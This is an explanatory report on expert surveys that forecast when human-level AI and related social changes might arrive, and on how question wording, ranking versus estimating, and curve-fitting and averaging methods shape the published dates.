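# Expert Forecasts of When AI Will Change Society, and How Asking for Dates or Rankings Alters the Answers

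## What experts are asked to forecast

Researchers have surveyed experts on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2009. They usually ask about the arrival of machines that can do whatever people can do. Some also ask about changes that might come with such machines, such as mass surveillance, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions) and settlements in space. Experts answer with years or probabilities, and their answers depend a good deal on exactly what the question describes.

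In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts had also run in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. This report discusses possible explanations later, alongside the experiments that change only a question's wording.

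### From beliefs to a date

Elicitation is a structured way of getting people to state their beliefs about uncertain matters, usually as probabilities or dates. The environmental-health paper *We're only in it for the knowledge?* gives Knol and colleagues' definition of expert elicitation: "a structured approach of consulting experts on a subject where there is insufficient knowledge". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes the European Food Safety Authority's formal protocol, which involves choosing the experts, drawing probability judgments from them, combining the judgments, and feeding back the resulting distribution. The authority considers the main drawback to be that doing this well takes a lot of resources.

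ESPAI does the same thing more cheaply and on a much larger scale. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them answered fixed-years questions, giving the probability that the event will have happened by each of three set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half answered fixed-probabilities questions, giving the years by which the probability that the event has happened will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

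Three points do not make a curve, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible and lopsided family of curves often used for waiting times, to each person's three pairs. This gives every expert *i* a cumulative probability curve F*ᵢ*(t): for each year t, the probability that the event has happened by then. The team then averaged the curves year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

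The median year is the year in which a curve reaches 50%. For the averaged curve on tasks, that was 2047.

So 2047 may not be any one expert's answer. Suppose three experts put the chance of some event by 2050 at 90%, 60% and 15%. The average is 55%, and the group's median year falls a little before 2050, even though one expert thinks the event is unlikely by then. A narrow confidence band around the average curve also doesn't mean that experts agree. The 2023 band was narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, as Grace and colleagues point out, and individual forecasts had not converged.

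A gamma curve also cannot represent the view that the event may never happen, because it always rises to 100% eventually. For someone with that view, the curve should level off at the probability that the event ever happens. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by splitting the question. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, accurate forecasters and the public that began in 2025. In the wave that the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, panelists first gave the probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, and then the year they expected it to arrive if it did.

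Suppose an expert gives an event a 60% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. The expert's overall probability for 2050 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The median year, when the overall probability reaches 50%, comes only when the conditional probability reaches 83%, which could be decades later. An expert who puts the chance of the event ever happening below 50% has no median year, but may still give one if a survey asks directly for a date.

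Respondents in most such surveys never see each other's answers, but in a Delphi study anonymous experts answer in rounds, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own. The medical review *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists the method's four features as anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to colleagues who seem more senior. They can still drift towards the group's average, so agreement in the last round could reflect better information or conformity. In a recent example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks on probability and severity over three rounds in late 2025.

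### What the machines have to do

The 2047 figure is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which by the survey's definition exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 figure is for full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither figure is a forecast of unemployment.

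Other studies use the same or similar terms for easier targets. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey, also asked about "HLMI", but defined it as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. LEAP's "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that could not do physical tasks such as folding a shirt might qualify as AGI under that definition, but it would fail ESPAI's definition of HLMI. A system that did everything well at twice a human's wage would also fail ESPAI's definition.

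Transformative AI, a looser term, means AI that changes society greatly. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four definitions that differ widely. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Michael Horowitz's 2018 definition requires only AI that goes beyond a narrow task and falls short of superintelligence, and today's language models arguably meet it.

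Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead propose three levels of AI-driven change. All three are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, knowledge and resources. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain as much as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. None of the levels requires a machine that equals humans at everything, so a date for HLMI is not necessarily a date for transformative AI, or vice versa.

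### Capability, deployment and social transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, distinguishes three stages that forecasts often conflate. Technical capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

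The gaps between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the lags will be as long as in the past. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

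Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which its human authors then checked and revised. The main dates it takes from ESPAI match the original, but its descriptions of them are less reliable. It attaches Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI to ESPAI's results, and it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, even though ESPAI told respondents to ignore adoption. On the survey's wording, 2047 and 2116 are both dates for capability, though some respondents may have had deployment in mind. The second error matters because it makes the gap between those dates look like a delay between capability and deployment.

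The four changes look quite different from stage to stage:

| | Technical capability | Deployment | Social transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Firms and governments use them widely | Jobs, output or the balance of power shift measurably |
| Mass surveillance | Software can track people across a whole population | A state runs such a system nationwide | People can no longer organize dissent |
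| Basic income | Hardly any new technology needed | A government pays everyone regularly | Work and poverty change |
| Space settlement | Transport and life support can keep people alive off Earth for good | People live there permanently | The settlement becomes a society of its own |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judged that a state with enough money could already carry out widespread surveillance. They thought that whether this would let authoritarian governments permanently suppress dissent depended more on politics than on technology. Experts who forecast mass surveillance by a given year are therefore mostly predicting what governments will do.

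Basic income is a policy that a parliament could adopt without any advance in AI, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treat it as a policy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked separately how fast AI would progress, what would happen to the economy at a given pace of progress, and what governments should do. For the last question, respondents estimated the effects of six policies, including basic income, and could support or oppose each one. Separating the questions also let the team see that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. If that holds more widely, experts would still disagree about many of the consequences of HLMI even if they knew exactly when it would arrive.

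Space settlement depends on rockets, closed life-support systems and funding. HLMI would presumably help a great deal, since "every task" includes aerospace engineering. But habitats would still have to be built, and the survey's HLMI date does not include construction time. The order of the four changes is also not fixed, since a country could introduce a basic income or a surveillance state long before machines match humans at everything.

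### Whom the studies ask

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. Their disagreement made it unclear what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Studies of forecasts about AI face the same problem, and they decide who counts as an expert in different ways.

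ESPAI counts as an expert anyone who published peer-reviewed work at a top AI venue in the previous year. These respondents know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research rather than AI forecasting, and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence AI. Questions about surveillance law, tax-funded incomes or life support on Mars depend mostly on factors outside AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) finds that predictions from within a single discipline tend to fare poorly, partly because each discipline covers only part of the subject. Avin would treat surveys as a record of which beliefs are prevalent, since every respondent could be wrong in the same way.

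Even among people who work on AI, forecasts depend on who is surveyed. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, including attendees of conferences on AGI and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved. The median answer was 90% among the AGI conference attendees and 50% among the most-cited authors.

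Economists are the natural people to ask about jobs and growth, but they are hard to recruit for long questionnaires. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists, AI company staff and policy researchers to a survey that took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. About 3% finished it. The final sample had 69 economists, only two from the study's "well-known" category, and they were younger and more likely to be European than the economists invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region changed little.

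Futurists, who study possible futures professionally, rely more on Delphi studies and scenarios than on one-off polls. Some exercises recruit participants even more loosely. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), the Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed experts from its own database and called the result nonscientific because the sample was not random. Percentages from such a canvass describe only the people who replied.

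Superforecasters are selected for their past accuracy. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their team recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that putting the best volunteers into elite teams was one of the methods their team used to win. Karger and colleagues count as superforecasters people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of that tournament, plus top performers on a later public platform, Good Judgment Open. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's questions concerned geopolitical events months to a year ahead, so it is uncertain whether superforecasters would be as accurate about the 2060s.

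By late 2026 AI systems were close to this standard. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts the best models near superforecaster accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

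## Why a ranking by likelihood can differ from a ranking by date

Even a perfect forecaster could not say which of two future events is more likely without knowing the deadline. Suppose the forecaster has a cumulative probability curve F(t) for each event. There are three obvious ways to rank the events:

- by probability at a chosen year, which compares how high the curves are in, say, 2050
- by median year, which compares when the curves reach 50%
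- by chance of ever happening, which compares the levels at which the curves flatten out

The resulting orders can disagree even though the forecaster's beliefs stay exactly the same.

### A worked example

Two invented events show how the rankings can differ. Event A might be a policy that a government will either adopt soon or forget about. It has a 50% chance of ever happening and, if it happens, a median wait of 10 years. Event B might be a huge engineering project that is slow but hard to stop. It has a 90% chance of ever happening and, if it happens, a median wait of 60 years.

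For simplicity, assume that the waiting times behave like radioactive decay. Of the futures in which A ever happens, half see it within 10 years, half of the rest see it within the next 10, and so on. With t in years from now:

F_A(t) = 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−t/10))

F_B(t) = 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/60))

After 15 years, 2^(−15/10) is about 0.354, so A's probability is 0.5 × 0.646, or 32%. For B, 2^(−15/60) is about 0.841, which gives 0.9 × 0.159, or 14%. The same calculation for other years gives:

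| Years from now | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 10% |
| 15 | 32% | 14% |
| 20 | 38% | 19% |
| 50 | 48% | 39% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% |
| Ever | 50% | 90% |

The curves cross at about 70 years, so A is more likely by any earlier deadline and B by any later one. B's median year is also about 70 years away, since 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/60)) equals 0.5 when t is about 70. A has no median year because its probability approaches 50% but never reaches it (the 50% entries in the table are rounded).

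The deadline in a survey question can therefore determine which event ranks as more likely. The expert gives A a higher probability than B at all three of ESPAI's usual deadlines (10, 20 and 50 years). Someone who saw only those answers would probably call A more likely, and couldn't tell that B is nearly twice as likely to happen eventually. A survey about the next 100 years would reverse the order, and both surveys would record the expert's beliefs correctly.

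With fixed-probabilities questions, the problem is instead that an event may never reach the given probability. A reaches 10% after about 3 years and B after about 10, but only B ever reaches 50%, and neither reaches 90%, because B's curve approaches 90% without getting there. An expert with these beliefs who has to give a year for 90% can only give an absurdly distant one or ignore the futures in which the event never happens.

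Asking "when will it happen?" encourages the expert to ignore the futures in which the event never happens. The expert then naturally gives the wait in the futures where it does happen, which is 10 years for A and 60 for B. This puts A first, even though B has the earlier median year across all futures and the higher chance of ever happening.

The problem is worse with an event C that has only a 10% chance of ever happening, but a median wait of 10 years if it does. B is more likely than C to happen by any deadline, yet the answers to "when?" put C 50 years ahead of B. Such dates can't be turned into a ranking by likelihood unless the experts also say how likely each event is to happen at all, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute's two-part question about human-level AI is useful.

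### "Likely" without a deadline

The problem remains if the question leaves out the date, because each respondent then has to choose one. Two experts who both held the curves above would give opposite rankings if one was thinking about the next 20 years and the other about the next few centuries, and they would seem to disagree about the future even though their forecasts were the same.

Words for likelihood also cause confusion because people interpret them differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people translated such words into numbers. For "possible", the middle half of the answers could span as much as 43 percentage points. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at about 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance".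 Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds than 30%.

People also interpret the same phrase differently for different events. Most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded higher than "a good chance" of rain. According to Mellers and colleagues, the interpretation depends on how desirable, severe and common the event is. An expert who calls both mass surveillance and a basic income "likely" may therefore have quite different probabilities in mind.

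Asking for an explicit ranking avoids vague words, but it doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are. An expert who gives event A 32% and event B 14% produces the same ranking as one who gives them 32% and 31%. As a result, combining experts' rankings can give a different order from averaging their probabilities. If two experts give A 31% and B 30%, and a third gives A 5% and B 80%, two of the three rank A first, but the average probability is 22% for A and 47% for B.

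There is some evidence that these lost details carry information. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10 percentage points measurably reduced their accuracy, and ranks are cruder than those rounded predictions. But the predictions were about events that would be settled fairly soon, and nobody knows whether experts can make such fine distinctions about the 2060s.

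### What coherence requires

Probability theory doesn't tell anyone what probability to give to a basic income by 2050. It does limit which answers can go together. For a single person's forecasts, four rules matter most here:

1. **The curve never falls.** If an event has happened by 2040, it has also happened by 2050, so its probability for 2050 can't be lower.
2. **Both question formats read the same curve.** An expert who gives 40% for 2050 in a fixed-years question should name 2050 when asked for the year in which the probability reaches 40%.
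3. **An event can't be likelier or earlier than something it requires.** A permanent settlement on Mars requires people to have landed there. At every date, the probability of a settlement can be at most the probability of a landing, so the median year for a settlement can't come first.
4. **Opposites add up to 100%.** An expert who gives 30% to "will have happened by 2050" has to give 70% to "will not have happened by 2050".

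On the face of it, ESPAI's 69-year gap between tasks and occupations breaks the third rule.

With a group, the result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Suppose two experts are both sure that an event will happen, with waits that follow the decay pattern above, and one has a median wait of 10 years and the other of 100. Their median waits average 55 years, but the average of their two curves reaches 50% after only about 26 years. Each expert is coherent, so the 29-year difference comes entirely from the averaging method. ESPAI avoids this problem by averaging curves for both question formats.

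### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

The third rule is easy to state, but people often break it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) contains the best-known demonstrations and calls the special case for combined events the conjunction rule. Under this rule, "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone, because every future that contains both also contains B.

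In one of their experiments, in July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so adding a condition more than tripled the estimate.

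Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how plausible the story is. An invasion of Poland is a good reason for breaking off relations, and without it the break seems unexplained. The same could easily happen with long-range forecasts about AI. "Mass unemployment leads to a basic income by 2045" is a better story than "a basic income by 2045", but it can't be more likely, since a government might introduce a basic income for some other reason.

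*The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) offers a more charitable interpretation. In ordinary language, "and" often implies a cause, so the forecasters may have estimated how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion. That probability can reasonably be higher than the probability of a suspension overall.

Hertwig and colleagues tested the idea by asking 80 students in Berlin which of two statements was more probable: that teenage smoking in Germany would fall by at least 15% by a set date, or that the tobacco tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall by that much. Sixty-four students broke the rule by choosing the longer statement. The students then ranked four versions of that statement by how well each matched their understanding of it. Of the 64 who broke the rule, 35 gave the top rank to a version with "and then", "and therefore"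 or an explicit cause. Of the 16 who obeyed it, 14 gave the top rank to the plain "and".

The ambiguity seems to explain only about half of the errors. The other 29 people who broke the rule apparently read "and" in the ordinary way and still thought the longer statement was more probable. Either way, a survey question about a basic income shouldn't mention unemployment unless it is explicitly about what would happen if unemployment rose.

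Detail can also raise an event's judged probability by reminding people of different ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. "Unpacking" an event, by listing some of the forms it could take, tends to increase its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives tends to decrease it.

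This could distort a comparison between the four changes in this report. A question that defined mass surveillance as "tracking people through cameras, phones, payments or online activity" would probably get higher likelihood estimates than one that said only "mass surveillance". If the same survey described space settlement in three words, some of the difference between the two forecasts would come from how much detail each description gave.

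### Ranking and estimating

People break the conjunction rule far more often when they rank events than when they estimate a number for each. Hertwig and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Hertwig based on the "Linda problem", in which people read about an outspoken woman concerned with social justice and judge what she probably does now. Hertwig's participants instead read about 200 similar women in an opinion poll. Some ranked three groups by size: bank tellers, active feminists, and bank tellers and active feminists. Others estimated the number of women in each group.

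Of the 25 people who ranked the groups, 21 (84%) put feminist bank tellers above bank tellers. Only 3 of the 23 who gave numerical estimates (13%) made the equivalent mistake. Part of the gap may come from another ambiguity, since "bank tellers and active feminists" can also mean everyone in either group. A different team used a clearer phrase and still found the mistake in 70% of rankings and 33% of estimates.

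One possible reason is that a ranking forces people to choose even when they think two options are about equally likely. Hertwig points out that most familiar rankings, such as medal tables or lists of billionaires, contain items that can't overlap. Someone who ranks "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may therefore take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that people who rank hypotheses may be judging how well the evidence supports each one, which can produce a different order from ranking them by probability.

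The assumption about overlap can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman had 103 physicians rank possible symptoms by likelihood for patients with conditions such as a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of the rankings that allowed the comparison placed an unlikely symptom plus a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Medical expertise evidently didn't prevent this error. Of the 62 physicians asked, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

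The causes are still disputed. In *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman jointly designed experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but still disagreed afterward. With the clearer phrase "feminist bank tellers", the conjunction effect appeared when the list also included unrelated items such as high school teachers, but disappeared without them. A later replication, Chandrashekar's *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), also had mixed results. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, the replication found the effect for Linda but not for James, a second invented character, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

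Despite this dispute, separate estimates seem safer when a survey's items overlap, as the four changes in this report do. A country could have human-level machines, mass surveillance and a basic income all at once, but an expert asked to rank them might assume that only one can come true. Researchers can also work out a ranking from separate probabilities, but not the reverse.

### How people handle deadlines

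Unlike the invented curves above, real forecasters' probabilities often barely change with the deadline. During the Syrian civil war, Mellers tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to estimate how likely the Assad regime was to fall within either three months or six. Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk had stayed constant, 40% over three months would have meant 64% over six. Superforecasters said 15% for three months and 24% for six months, much closer to the 28% that a constant risk would imply.

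Syria was an extreme case, and ordinary forecasters did somewhat better on other questions. But *The sensitivity of subjective probability to time and elicitation method* (Loomes and Mehta, 2007) also found that people's judgments about public and personal events depended only weakly on the length of the period, even among people who handled pure games of chance well. If AI experts have the same weakness, a single probability "by 2050" may mostly reflect a general impression of how plausible the event is. Comparing it with a probability "by 2035" for another event from another survey would be risky.

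Asking about several dates may improve people's uncertainty ranges. *Unpacking the Future* reports experiments, some with professionals, in which people considered nearer dates before a distant one. Their ranges for the distant date became wider and better calibrated, meaning the true values fell inside the ranges about as often as they should.

The choice between dates and probabilities also matters for an event that is certain to happen. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, asked British adults about their own deaths. Some stated an age directly, while others gave probabilities for the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's probabilities to find the age at which the chance of having died reached 50%. ESPAI uses a very similar method for its fixed-years questions. Within each format, half of the questions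 asked what age people would live to and half asked what age they would die by.

With the die-by wording, the fitted curves implied deaths nine years earlier than the ages people stated directly. Some of that gap could be legitimate, because a person's best guess need not be the median of their curve. The effect of the wording is harder to justify, because the probabilities of dying by a given age and living to it must add up to 100%. Compared with the live-to wording, the die-by wording shortened expected life by about seven years among people who gave probabilities, but lengthened it by three years among people who stated an age.

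Comerford and Robinson confirmed the lengthening in a representative British sample but couldn't explain it. It may occur because "the age you will die by" sounds like an upper limit. They also had to exclude the answers of 28 of the 220 people who gave probabilities, because these people gave themselves a better chance of being alive at an older age than at a younger one, which cannot be true. Of those 28 people, 24 had seen the die-by wording.

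Comerford and Robinson lean towards the view that probabilities are too hard for people and surveys should ask for dates, and they recommend finding a method that doesn't require percentages. An experiment by Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, supports the opposite view. Participants either judged probabilities for fixed values of an uncertain quantity or found the values that matched fixed probabilities. Judging probabilities for fixed values, the equivalent of fixed years, gave slightly but consistently more accurate and precise results, with fewer curves that fell where they should have risen. Most participants also preferred this method.

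The two results don't strictly conflict. Abbas and colleagues compared two ways of drawing a whole curve, while Comerford and Robinson compared a curve with a single date, which leaves out most of what the person believes. Neither comparison shows which format is better for events decades away. AI Impacts (2017) found that AI researchers gave later forecasts when asked about fixed years than when asked about fixed probabilities, but said it didn't know which answers were more reliable.

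The way a question expresses its deadline may also affect the answer. *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in temporal discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) reports two online experiments in which people compared a period given as an end date with one given as a number of days. In both, the period with the end date seemed shorter. Nobody seems to have tested whether this carries over from days to decades. If it does, "2056" would seem closer to experts than "30 years from now", and those asked about "2056" might give the same event a lower probability.

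## Surveys that date human-level machines

Most surveys of AI specialists since 2012 give a 50% chance of human-level machines by a year between 2040 and the 2070s. The specialists agree less than this range suggests, because each research team defined "human-level" differently and used its own method to combine the answers into one year.

### The early surveys

The survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, conducted in 2012 and 2013, found a median estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But it used the easier definition of HLMI, which covers only "most" human professions, so a machine could meet it without being able to do surgery.

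*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), by Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee, reports a 2018 survey of people at AI conferences that asked about percentages of tasks instead of "most" tasks. The median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, so a survey about "every task" can produce a much later date than one about "most tasks", even if the same people answer both.

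In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They wrote to 2,652 people and 524 took part, according to Grace and colleagues. Zhang's *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) puts the 50% year at 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every human task. The team also resurveyed people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. That group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the shift was not statistically significant.

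### ESPAI from 2016 to 2023

ESPAI is the best series for following opinion over time, because the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. In 2022 the survey went to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people responded. In 2023 AI Impacts invited all the authors it could find from those two conferences and four more venues, which is how the total reached 2,778. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the totals for any one forecast are smaller:

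| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The counts for 2016 include invalid answers, and Grace and colleagues also give 2136 as that year's date for FAOL.

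The 50% year for HLMI hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. In the 2023 data, respondents from the two original conferences and from the four new venues gave 50% years for HLMI only about three months apart. For FAOL the difference was six years, still small next to the 48-year shift since 2022.

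Respondents also had to assume, for the HLMI question but not the FAOL question, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 date therefore leaves out any chance they saw of, say, a war that stops research for decades. A date that allowed for such disasters would presumably be somewhat later.

ESPAI also contains a cruder forecast. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered since they started. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything. The projection is probably too late,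 because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to be out yet.

### From three answers to one year

ESPAI respondents entered numbers, and the researchers fitted curves to them, which respondents did not see. For HLMI, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other milestones used 50 years instead of 40. This difference came from a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept so that results would stay comparable.

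The team first cleaned the data. In 2023 it removed 555 of 17,793 answers because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible. When a respondent had typed "2033" where the question wanted a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It changed "never" to 100,000,000 years. (In 2022 it had used the largest number that any other respondent gave.)

Among people who gave a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years, so the team couldn't average everyone's years. Fewer than one answer in a hundred has to be "never" to produce that mean. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because a person who thinks an event will never happen contributes a probability close to 0% for each year.

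The gamma curves supply everyone's probability for the same years. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. Roughly speaking, a larger k delays the start of the rise, and a larger θ stretches the whole curve over a longer period. Suppose someone's answers give probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years ahead. A computer searches for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

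[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

The sum is zero when the curve F passes through all three points. F has only two numbers to adjust, so it usually misses at least one of the person's answers slightly.

Here is an invented example with two respondents, both with k = 2. For that shape, the gamma curve has a simple formula:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

Let θ be 10 for respondent A and 60 for respondent B. A then reaches 50% after about 17 years, and B after about 101. The average is just the midpoint of their probabilities in each year:

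| Years from now | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% | 14% |
| 20 | 59% | 4% | 32% |
| 36 | 87% | 12% | 50% |
| 50 | 96% | 20% | 58% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 100% | 85% | 92% |

If A and B had been the only respondents to the 2023 survey, the published year would have been 2059. A thinks the event will almost certainly have happened by then, and B thinks it almost certainly won't have.

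The average also rises over a very long period. It reaches 10% after 8 years, almost entirely because of A, but takes about 180 years to reach 90% because B's curve rises so slowly. So when respondents disagree strongly, the early part of the average curve mostly reflects those who expect the event soon, and the late part mostly reflects those who don't. AI Impacts got the 2047 date by averaging 1,714 curves in the same way.

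### What changes when the analysis changes

Each of these steps involves a choice. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data with different choices to see which ones affected the results.

Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through every answer barely moved the average, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Some were terrible, though. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%, which turned odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1. This happened partly because the formula above uses squared differences, which count an error of 5 percentage points equally near 50% and near 99%, even though it changes the odds far more near 99%. Adamczewski estimates that this equal treatment makes more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

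The method of combining the curves mattered more. The main alternative to the mean is the median, which is the middle value of everyone's probabilities for a given year. If a third respondent with the same curve as A joined the example above, the median curve would be A's, which reaches 50% after 17 years and 90% after 39. The mean of the three curves would reach 50% after 25 years and 90% only after 146, because B still counts for a third of it.

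The ESPAI data follow a similar pattern. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey, the median curve starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, so it rises over a shorter period. The two curves reach 50% in very similar years for HLMI and FAOL, so the 2047 and 2116 dates are fairly safe from this criticism, but the years for 10% or 90% are not.

For FAOL by 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found two big clusters of respondents, one giving probabilities near 0% and the other near 100%. An average of around 50% therefore describes almost none of them well. It could suggest that the typical researcher is unsure whether machines will be able to do every job by 2100, when many are close to certain that they will or that they won't. Opinion on HLMI was also very spread out, but it didn't split into two camps.

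The doubters also give the FAOL curve a very long tail. The mean curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116), but it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. As long as a quarter of the respondents are close to 0%, the mean can't rise above about 75%, however confident everyone else is.

The year 2843 is not a reliable estimate. At least 15% of the people who answered fixed-years questions gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. They could not indicate whether they expected it in 60 years or 6,000, and any curve that stays at zero for long enough fits their three answers of 0% perfectly. The distant part of the tail may therefore depend heavily on the fitting procedure.

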